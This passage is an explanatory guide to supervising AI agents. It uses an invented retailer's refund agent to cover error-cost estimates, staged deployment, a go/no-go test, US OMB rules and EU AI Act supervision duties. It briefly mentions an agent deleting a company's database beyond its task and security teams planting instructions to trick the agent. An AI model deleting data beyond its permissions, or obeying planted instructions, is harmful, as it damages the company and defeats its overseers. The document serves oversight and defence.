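Even with these replies, evidence is still needed. If supervision works in some settings and fails in others, an employer has to find out which kind it has. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, adds that supervisors may lack competence or have harmful incentives, so the test should cover the people and their working conditions as well as the interface. Public approval makes sense for a government but not for a retailer, which could adopt only the first stage, by planting errors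 before launch to see whether supervisors catch them.

### Could an agent run without human review?

Some systems may work better without people involved in each decision. Suppose 20 of the refund agent's 1,500 daily refunds are wrong. Reviewers check all 1,500 and correct eight of the 20, but they also wrongly reject 1% of the 1,480 correct refunds, which adds about 15 errors. The total rises from 20 to about 27. Green would let an algorithm make most decisions where they require little discretion and tests show that it is reliable, because too much human involvement could make them worse.

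This is a good objection to requiring approval for every refund. But the retailer still needs somebody who can notice that refunds have doubled and stop the agent. Evidence that a system works well without supervision also has to come from people who checked its results.

Automatic limits and monitoring agents could replace some human review. ASD's ACSC recommends that a second agent check new tasks against the organisation's policy before the first agent carries them out. Approval from several agents may be enough for moderate-stakes actions, but high-stakes actions should also need a person's approval.

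Software doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But two safeguards are less useful if they miss the same errors. The testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but only about 5% of those the automatic check had let through. A second agent that uses the same model and the same outdated returns policy as the refund agent may approve its mistakes. A fixed payment limit avoids this problem, but it can't detect a wrong refund below the limit, such as one of £48.

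Scale is another objection. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. Jason Bloomberg, an industry analyst, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026) that agents act in seconds while companies govern them through meetings, audits and legal reviews. An agent could therefore do a lot of damage before anyone reviewed its actions.

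It is impractical for people to watch thousands of agents continuously, but companies can choose how many agents to run and how fast they work. A retailer that can supervise 400 requests a day but not 2,000 could give the agent only 400. Bloomberg doubts that companies will accept such limits for long, because they buy agents to work faster and employ fewer people. These motives are a reason to expect commercial pressure against supervision, but they don't show that supervision is unnecessary.

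Supervision is a matter of degree. Operators who catch 40% of errors help, but they are not reliable, and Sterz and colleagues require only that an operator know enough to reduce the risk in question. The detection rate below which an agent should stop depends on how much damage the missed errors do.

### What missed errors cost

A simple estimate of the daily loss is:

number of errors × share that reviewers miss × average cost of an error

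If an agent issues 20 wrong refunds a day at £60 each, reviewers who check all 20 before the money leaves and catch 40% of them will miss 12, which costs £720 a day. If they check only a random fifth of all refunds, they will see about four of the wrong ones and catch an average of 1.6, so the loss rises to £1,104 a day.

The benefit is larger. Deciding 2,000 requests by hand at six minutes each would take 200 hours a day, and the five employees have only 40. If an hour of staff time costs £15, the agent saves the retailer £2,400 a day in additional staff, before the cost of running the agent. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, the 20 errors would cost only £1,200. Poor supervision of individual refunds is therefore not enough reason to switch off this agent, as long as the number and size of its errors stay within these bounds. (The estimate leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly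 refuses, and those losses are harder to price.)

The same arithmetic shows when weak supervision does more harm than good. Suppose that without reviewers, the managers would limit refunds to £100 and the average wrong refund would be £40, so twenty errors would cost £800. Because they have reviewers, the managers allow refunds of up to £200, and the average error rises to £60. The reviewers now have to stop a third of the errors to bring the loss back to £800. If they stop only 10%, the loss is £1,080, and the retailer also has to pay the reviewers.

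Suppose the agent also has permission to export customer records, and that sending them to the wrong person would cost the retailer £500,000. The table shows the average daily loss from this one kind of error.

| How often the agent makes the error | Loss per day if reviewers catch 40% | Loss per day if reviewers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 days | £60 | £5 |
| Once in 500 days | £600 | £50 |
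| Once in 50 days | £6,000 | £500 |

The retailer's decision now depends on how often the error happens, which it can't measure in time. To be 95% confident that the error happens less than once in 500 days, it would need nearly 1,500 days without the error. That is about four years, during which the model and instructions would probably change many times.

Averages can also make a rare disaster look affordable. If the rare error happens once in 500 days and reviewers catch 40% of such errors, the agent would lose an average of £1,320 a day across all its errors, less than the £2,400 it saves. But a single export that reviewers miss would wipe out about 298 days of the £1,680 daily saving that remains after ordinary errors. A large retailer might survive that loss, but a small one might go bankrupt before it had run the agent long enough for the average to apply.

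For errors of this size, the retailer should consider the worst case before the average. Removing the export permission would be cheaper than hiring better reviewers and would work even when the reviewers are tired.

### Options short of refusal

If nobody can supervise an agent with its current permissions, removing some of them may make it easy to supervise. The retailer can change the agent in several ways before deciding not to run it.

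| Option | At the refund desk | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | The agent can read an order but cannot export customer records | Staff have to prepare exports |
| Reversible actions only | The agent drafts emails and prepares refunds, but staff send and pay them | Much of the time saved |
| Slower operation | Payments wait, and the payment system stops them if the day's total passes £100,000 | Customers wait longer, especially on busy days |
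| Test environment | The agent decides copies of real requests while staff decide the originals | All the time saved during the test |
| Smaller task | The agent handles only lost parcels, with no photos or tea sets | Staff decide the remaining requests |

These changes address different problems. A waiting period gives operators more time to intervene, but it won't help anyone recognise a wrong refund. Errors are easier to recognise when the task is smaller, though a faulty stop button would still need repair. The daily ceiling can't detect individual errors, but it would limit extra payments to about £10,000 on a day when the agent would normally pay £90,000.

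If the task becomes small enough, the retailer may no longer need an agent. A fixed script can refund every parcel that the courier has confirmed as lost, and its actions are easier to predict than an agent's. ASD's ACSC recommends considering such alternatives, including dropping low-value work.

Refusing to run the agent makes sense when a serious error remains possible after these changes, or when the changes remove the reason for having the agent. If staff have to repeat all the agent's work to make it safe, they could do the work without the agent.

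### Advice from six cyber agencies

In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They describe human oversight, strong governance and monitoring as prerequisites. Until standards and testing methods improve, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

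The refund agent may not meet this standard. Most of its payments are small, but it reads customers' names, addresses and orders, which many people would consider sensitive. The guidance also includes advice on approving high-stakes actions, so ASD's ACSC and its partners seem to recognise that some organisations will go beyond low-risk tasks.

They recommend introducing an agent in stages, giving it more access and autonomy as the organisation learns how it behaves. Continuous evaluation should show when to extend the agent's role and when to reduce it after a failure. The retailer could first run the agent on copies of requests, then let it issue refunds of up to £20 with approval, then up to £50 without approval, and only later up to £150. Each step should depend on the evaluation results, because three months without reported errors may only mean that nobody noticed them.

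The retailer also needs to decide in advance what would move the agent back a stage. If a new model fails a stop drill while its payment limit is £150, the limit should return to £50 until the team has fixed the problem. Managers may find it difficult to lower the limit once they have moved staff to other work.

The guidance doesn't bind private companies. The agencies base it on security risks and scenarios, not on experiments that compare staged and immediate deployment. The case for staged deployment is mainly practical, because an error in a £20 refund costs less than the same error in a £150 refund, and the team can learn from either.

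### The US rule on stopping high-impact AI

US federal agencies have a stricter rule, set out in the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum covers AI in general, not only agents. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

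For high-impact uses, agencies must:

- test the AI before deployment;
- assess its likely effects, with an independent review;
- monitor its performance and any harm;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people access to a human review and an appeal where appropriate;
- allow users and the public to give feedback where appropriate.

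Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The memorandum exempts small, temporary pilots under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a specific system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The rule doesn't apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices.

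OMB doesn't require human approval for every action. Its example is an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. An agency using one must still decide who is accountable for it and how to oversee it. But the memorandum does not explicitly require agencies to measure how many errors their overseers catch, which is the evidence Green wants before adoption.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and reported that the deadline led some to stop or withdraw systems. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy instead reclassified two uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental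 Protection Agency reclassified one, which exempted those uses from the requirements. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

Reclassification can be legitimate, since an agency may have applied the label too broadly at first. Reclassification also shows that a rule about stopping AI depends heavily on who decides which systems it covers.

In August 2026, for example, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring, including helping to evaluate applicants, are generally not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Agencies don't have to carry out the minimum testing and monitoring for uses that are not high-impact. OPM's reasoning depends partly on an official independently reviewing the data and the logic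 before adopting the AI's work.

OPM adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a system, and M-25-21 also allows a system to be labeled high-impact when a person is involved. The argument is reasonable if officials review each case independently. But if they skim the AI's summary and agree, the system avoids other safeguards because of a review that doesn't replace them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that a tool can strongly influence a hiring decision and still escape the requirements.

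M-25-21 was still shaping agency policy in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) describes a new directive that partly follows it. The directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions. Such waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that a rule that provides for its own waiver is not a rule.

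### A go or no-go test

An operations team can turn these arguments into six questions. The team should answer them separately for each kind of action, because an agent may be safe to use for refunds but not for emails.

| Question | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|
| Do the operators know what the agent may do and where it fails? | They pass a prediction test on the current version |
| Can they see an error without relying on the agent's report? | They find planted errors in the payment or email system |
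| Is the loss from missed errors acceptable? | The estimated daily loss is below a limit that a named manager has approved |
| Can they stop the action before the harm is done? | In a drill, the total time is shorter than the intervention window |
| Do they have the time, authority and incentive to act? | Staffing covers the reviews, nobody needs permission to stop the agent, and no bonus depends on approvals |
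| Could the company bear the worst error if everyone missed it? | A technical limit keeps the damage below an agreed amount |

The team should count "we don't know" as a no. It should also use cautious estimates, such as the lowest plausible detection rate instead of the measured one. If the lowest plausible rate is 19% and the measured rate is 40%, the estimated cost of 20 wrong refunds a day would be £972 daily instead of £720, even if the reviewers looked at every one.

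If the answer to the question about the worst error is no, the agent should not take that action until the team has reduced the possible damage. If the answer to any other question is no, the agent should not take the action either, unless the company could accept the loss with no human review and a technical limit keeps the loss from growing. In that case, the team should describe the action as unsupervised, so that nobody relies on a check that doesn't exist. Somebody must still watch the totals and be able to stop the agent.

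Someone whose targets depend on launching the agent should not decide whether it runs. The team should repeat the test after any change to the model, instructions, permissions or staffing.

The refund agent's small refunds could pass. If reviewers caught none of 20 errors, the retailer would lose £1,200, less than the £1,500 a day the manager might accept, and the daily ceiling limits a sudden rise. Emails that the agent writes freely would fail, because nobody could stop an email containing another customer's address in time. The retailer could let the agent send only fixed templates and have staff write everything else. Exports of customer records would also fail, because one error could cost £500,000 and nothing limits the damage. The agent would therefore start work without permission to export records.

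## How supervision duties are assigned

The retailer has decided that its refund agent can run within certain limits, so it must now choose who watches the agent, who may stop it, who reads its logs and who tests its operators. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties, but most of them apply only to AI classed as high-risk and don't start until December 2027. For other agents, companies rely mainly on voluntary guidance, internal rules and contracts.

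### Which agents count as high-risk

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. The Act has no separate category for them, so an agent is high-risk only if it meets the same criteria as any other AI system.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. The second covers AI with a purpose listed in *Annex III*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and does only a narrow procedural or preparatory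 task, unless it profiles people.

For the invented retailer, the rules would probably work out like this:

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Decides refunds for kettles | No, because this purpose is not on the list |
| Shortlists applicants for warehouse jobs | Yes |
| Decides whether a customer's credit is good enough to pay in instalments | Yes |
| Looks for fraudulent refund claims | No |
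| Rates the five operators' speed and accuracy | Yes, because the list includes monitoring and evaluating workers |
| Converts applicants' CVs to one file format | No, because this is a narrow procedural task |

The high-risk list classifies agents by their purpose rather than by the actions they can take. The PocketOS agent could delete a company's entire database, but its purpose, fixing a test environment, is not on the list. An agent that ranks CVs is high-risk even if it can't change any records. Most agents that file receipts, answer customers or write code are outside the high-risk rules, however much damage their permissions would let them do.

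The provider's description largely determines an agent's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) proposed that an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Under the draft, excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

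A deployer also legally becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the retailer also used its refund agent to shortlist job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that use, and the refund desk staff would probably not realise it.

Some rules still apply to agents outside the category. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have covered agents that deal with people, so customers should normally be able to tell that they are writing to an AI. Data protection law also applies. The retailer pays refunds in pounds, so it is presumably British, but the Act can still apply to it even though Britain has left the EU. The Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies outside the EU if people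 in the EU use what their AI produces.

### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build supervision measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

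The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that supervisors must be able to do. The right-hand column applies them to a recruitment agent at the retailer.

| Supervisors must be able to | For the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misjudges career breaks, and see how many such applicants it rejects |
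| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a ranked list tempts recruiters to accept its order |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means a good match or only a better match than the other applicants |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Stop it without leaving some applicants rejected but never informed |

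For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities.

Article 14 covers the four conditions from Passi and Singh. It also names automation bias, but only requires the provider to help supervisors remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this approach because the bias also comes from a system's design and the conditions of its use, and because awareness is hard to enforce. Beyond confirming that a manual contains a warning, an authority can't easily check whether a recruiter remembers it at the end of a shift.

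Experiments also suggest that a warning alone has little effect. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, but participants still missed most of the silent errors.

The article sets no minimum for how many errors supervisors must catch and no maximum for how long a stop may take. It requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have to work out what that means for each system. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guide to applying the article. A single number is unlikely to suit both a surgical robot and a CV sorter, but having none lets a provider claim that supervision is effective without measuring it.

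### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

The deployer of a high-risk system has its own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
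- monitor the system, and suspend it if following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system on them;
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

The supervisors must be "natural persons", meaning human beings. A second agent can help them monitor the first, but the retailer can't appoint it as a supervisor.

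Recruiters might notice that the agent rejects nearly everyone who took time off to care for a child. If the retailer followed the instructions and has reason to think that the agent is discriminating, it must suspend the agent and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, even if it hasn't proved the cause. After a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, the retailer must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

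The duty to suspend falls on the company, and Article 26 doesn't specify how much authority the individual supervisor needs. If a recruiter can reverse a rejection but needs a director's permission to stop the agent, the agent can continue to make similar rejections in the meantime. The article also doesn't limit the number of cases per supervisor. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read an application, but the text doesn't mention time.

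An adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act writes in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many of them misread their duties as "the vendor's job". The adviser expects authorities to ask for evidence of how a company uses, monitors and logs each system and escalates problems, which a policy that quotes Article 26 would not provide.

Banks already have detailed rules on internal governance, so a bank that follows those rules automatically meets Article 26's monitoring duty. It stores the system's logs with the documents that financial law already requires. As worded, the exception to the monitoring duty covers only monitoring, so a bank that uses an agent to assess borrowers still has to give the supervising staff the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

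The high-risk list also includes agents that assess whether someone can repay a loan, but it excludes those that detect financial fraud. A fraud-detection agent that wrongly blocks a bank customer's card may therefore fall outside Article 26, in which case the bank's supervision of it depends on financial law and the bank's own procedures.

### AI literacy since the 2026 amendment

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to nearly every organisation that provides or deploys AI, including the retailer if the Act covers it. The original version required measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Under the new text, they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

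The measures must still take into account what employees already know and how they will use the AI. An hour of training on how the refund agent typically behaves would therefore satisfy the article better than a general video about the history of AI.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that strict obligations did not suit all organisations and especially burdened smaller ones. This is a fair point about a shop where two people use a chatbot to write advertisements. It is less convincing for an employer whose staff supervise £90,000 of refunds a day, and the amended article treats both the same way.

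A retailer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a training session, even if staff forgot it within a month. The Act doesn't require a prediction test, which would show whether staff had learned anything. Supervisors of high-risk systems will have to meet a higher standard, because Article 26 requires them to have the necessary competence.

### When the duties apply

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new dates.

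| Duty | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | Unchanged |
| Articles 14 and 26, for purposes on the high-risk list | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The EU delayed the rules because the technical standards that providers need and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who wants stricter supervision might instead object that the delay lets companies use recruitment agents for another year without meeting Article 26.

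Many of those agents will remain exempt for longer than that, because the high-risk rules cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

This exemption made more sense for software that stays the same for years. A recruitment agent deployed in November 2027 may have a new model by February and new instructions every week. Most companies will soon lose the exemption if each new model counts as a significant change. But if no new model counts, a company could replace every part that affects an agent's decisions and still keep the exemption.

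### Guidance from Singapore and elsewhere

Singapore's voluntary framework covers agents of every kind, so it applies more directly to the refund desk than Article 26 does. Its premise is that the organisation deploying an agent, and the people who oversee it, remain accountable for what the agent does. IMDA divides the work among four groups.

| Group | Responsibilities | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
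| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation procedures | Decide that the agent may pay refunds but not export customer records |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Build the approval screen and run old requests through each new version |
| Security teams | Set minimum protections and regularly try to break them | Send the agent messages with planted instructions |
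| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow policies and report problems | Review refunds and report mistakes |

The five operators would belong to the last group, which has duties but no stated power to stop anything. IMDA offers the division only as an illustration, and elsewhere its framework describes people who can pause an agent or take over its work. Still, a company that copied these four rows into its own policy would leave out the operator's most important power, which is to stop the agent.

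PwC Singapore assigns a use case owner and a technology risk team to its report-drafting agents, in addition to the technical team and the subject specialists who check each draft. The owner confirms that the business needs the system, remains accountable for its responsible use and makes sure that suitable human oversight exists. The risk team advises on access rights, data sources and other controls. The technical team also watches for changes to the underlying model and manages updates, so that users don't have to.

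The owner is the role most worth copying, because somebody has to notice when each of the other three groups assumes another is handling a problem. PwC's drafts wait until specialists review them, but the refund agent pays out money as it works, so the retailer also needs to decide who is on duty at any given moment.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions in September 2025. In it, the EDPS challenges several optimistic assumptions about what supervisors can achieve and suggests measures for both providers and deployers. The paper doesn't create new legal duties, but its sceptical view is useful when assessing policies that treat a person's presence as proof of safety.

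Australia's 2025 technical standard for AI in government organises its requirements by stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. Organisations that divide duties by team can easily miss decommissioning. When the retailer replaces its refund agent, somebody has to keep the old agent's logs and withdraw its credentials. Otherwise, a payment key may remain in a forgotten file, as PocketOS's access token did.

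### The duty table for the refund agent

The retailer can combine these ideas in one table. The people and times are invented, like the retailer.

| Duty | Who | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the agent runs and what loss is acceptable | Operations director, as the agent's owner | Before launch and after any major change | Signed go or no-go test |
| Keep the operating sheet up to date | Returns manager | The day anything changes | Dated copies |
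| Watch alerts | The duty operator named on the rota | Whenever the agent is running | Rota and alert log |
| Decide approval requests and check finished refunds | All operators | Daily | Decisions, and errors by type |
| Pause payments or stop the agent | Any operator, without asking | As soon as something looks seriously wrong | Time of the order and of the last payment |
| Take over an unanswered alert | A second operator, then the returns manager | After 5 and 10 minutes | Alert log |
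| Withdraw the agent's credentials | IT desk | Within 10 minutes of a call | Drill results |
| Review logs for failed tools and repeated errors | An engineer and the returns manager | Weekly | List of findings and corrections |
| Train and retest operators | Returns manager | Before their first shift, after each new model and every six months | Prediction test scores |
| Try to trick the agent with planted instructions | Security team | Every three months | Test report |
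| Announce changes and disclose known failures | Provider | 14 days before a change, or at once for a new failure | Written notice |

The operations director needs a deputy, because a new model may arrive while the director is on holiday.

The escalation times are based on the 30 minutes that each payment waits before it goes to the bank. If neither the duty operator nor the second operator responds to an alert about a serious error, the returns manager receives it after 10 minutes. If the manager doesn't respond either, software automatically pauses all payments after 15 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes for the pause to take effect.

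The agent pays about 150 refunds an hour. Without an automatic pause, if the whole team took an hour's lunch break at once, 75 refunds worth about £4,500 would reach the bank before anyone could look at them. The other 75 would still be waiting when the team came back.

Operators also need to know that an unnecessary stop will not count against them. A 20-minute pause delays about 50 refunds, which few customers will notice. If the agent is making a serious mistake and nobody stops it, it could send £3,000 to the wrong people in the same time. An operator who has to explain every false alarm to a manager will probably wait for more evidence, and that delay does more harm than most false alarms.

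The duties also have to fit into the working day. The five employees have 40 hours between them, and the work described so far already uses all of them:

| Work | Hours a day |
|---|---|
| Check 300 random refunds at 4 minutes each | 20 |
| Decide 120 approval requests at 4 minutes each | 8 |
| Handle 100 cases the agent passes on, at 6 minutes each | 10 |
| Practise without the agent (10 hours a week) | 2 |
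| **Total** | **40** |

The agent runs for ten hours a day, so watching its alerts takes another ten hours of staff time, which nobody has. No time is set aside for breaks, training or drills either. The retailer could free the ten hours by halving the random sample to 150 refunds, but the chance of noticing at least one error a day would fall from 70% to 45%, assuming that 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers notice 40% of the errors they see. Otherwise, it has to hire more staff or give the agent fewer requests.

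This calculation is a good test of any duty table. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human in the loop needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at the start and save a great deal later. A duty with no hours set aside for it is hardly a real job. The initial cost may also be more than "a little" for the refund desk, where watching alerts properly would take more than one full-time employee.

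Log review needs a limit too. If the retailer voluntarily kept its traces for six months, as Article 26 requires for high-risk systems, it would have around 366,000 of them. The weekly review should therefore start with traces that show failed tools, repeated payments or blocked actions. The rest are still useful for finding out when a newly discovered error began.

The duties in the provider's row are enforceable only if they are in the contract. IMDA advises deployers to settle who is responsible for what, especially for security, performance and data protection, and to ask how the agent handles data. It also recommends records of the agent's tool calls and separate, limited access keys. The retailer should add to the contract notice of model changes, a list of known failures, a sealed test copy, and a maximum time for the stop button to take effect. If the provider refuses, IMDA suggests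 building the agent in-house, choosing another product or restricting what the agent may do.

### How companies supervise agents in practice

Most agents seem to run for only a short time before a person gets involved. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) and found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

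These figures suggest that companies don't yet trust agents with long, unsupervised tasks, or at least didn't in 2025. They are weaker evidence that the supervision is good. The refund agent also takes about ten steps per request, and it can pay out £150 in that time. A short task gives the agent fewer chances to go wrong, but the money may still leave before anyone sees the result.

"Human evaluation" can also refer to different activities, such as a developer reading 50 answers before launch or an operator checking refunds every day. Only the operator could notice an error that began after launch. The study relies on practitioners' reports about their own systems and doesn't measure how many errors their reviewers caught. It therefore shows how common human review is, but the experiments on missed errors are better evidence of how well it works.

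### Blame without power

A table with names in it also makes it easier to find someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, called this danger the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

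One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on those mistakes and gave too little attention to how automation had changed the pilots' role and skills.

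The same thing could happen on a smaller scale at the refund desk. If a manager gives an operator thirty seconds per case and the operator approves a wrong refund, the log records the operator's name but not the manager's time limit.

The AI Act offers some protection against this. Its duties fall on providers and deployers, which are normally organisations. A deployer that appoints a supervisor without the necessary authority or support breaches Article 26. But the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining that supervisor, and Article 26 doesn't cover the refund desk. An inspector would also find a missing training certificate more easily than an unrealistic workload.

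It would be a mistake to conclude that operators should have no duties. If nobody in particular has to watch the alerts, each of the five can reasonably assume that a colleague is doing it. A fairer approach is to hold people responsible for what they could have prevented. Suppose the agent overpays for a tea set, and nobody stops the payment:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
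| A new model overpays for sets, and the provider gave no notice | The provider |
| The operator had thirty seconds for a four-minute check | Whoever set the workload, and the owner who accepted it |
| The operator pressed "Pause payments", but the payment continued | Whoever built and tested the button |
| The operator had enough time, knew about tea sets and approved the refund without opening the case | The operator |

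Several of these are often true at once, and an investigation that starts with the person named in the log tends to stop there. The retailer should therefore check for all of them before it speaks to the operator.

Some proposals would divide responsibility more evenly between providers and deployers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that technical standards should hold both parties accountable and draw on research into how people work with AI. A provider might then have to show that people can find errors on its approval screen, and a deployer might have to show that its staff have time to use the screen properly. Sharing responsibility is sensible because neither party can fix the problem alone, but it depends on standards that are already late.

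The 2026 amendment takes a first step by requiring the original provider to share information when another company turns its system into a high-risk one. The provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, supply technical documents and allow access for testing, and it can be fined if it doesn't. But providers can easily avoid these duties, because the text, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, exempts any provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

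The rule also doesn't help the refund desk, because the retailer is not turning its agent into a high-risk system. The retailer must therefore get the list of known failures by contract, and a small retailer may have little influence over a large software company. If the provider won't say how the agent handles tea sets, the operations director can exclude tea sets from the agent's task, which is fairer than expecting an operator to catch errors that nobody has described.
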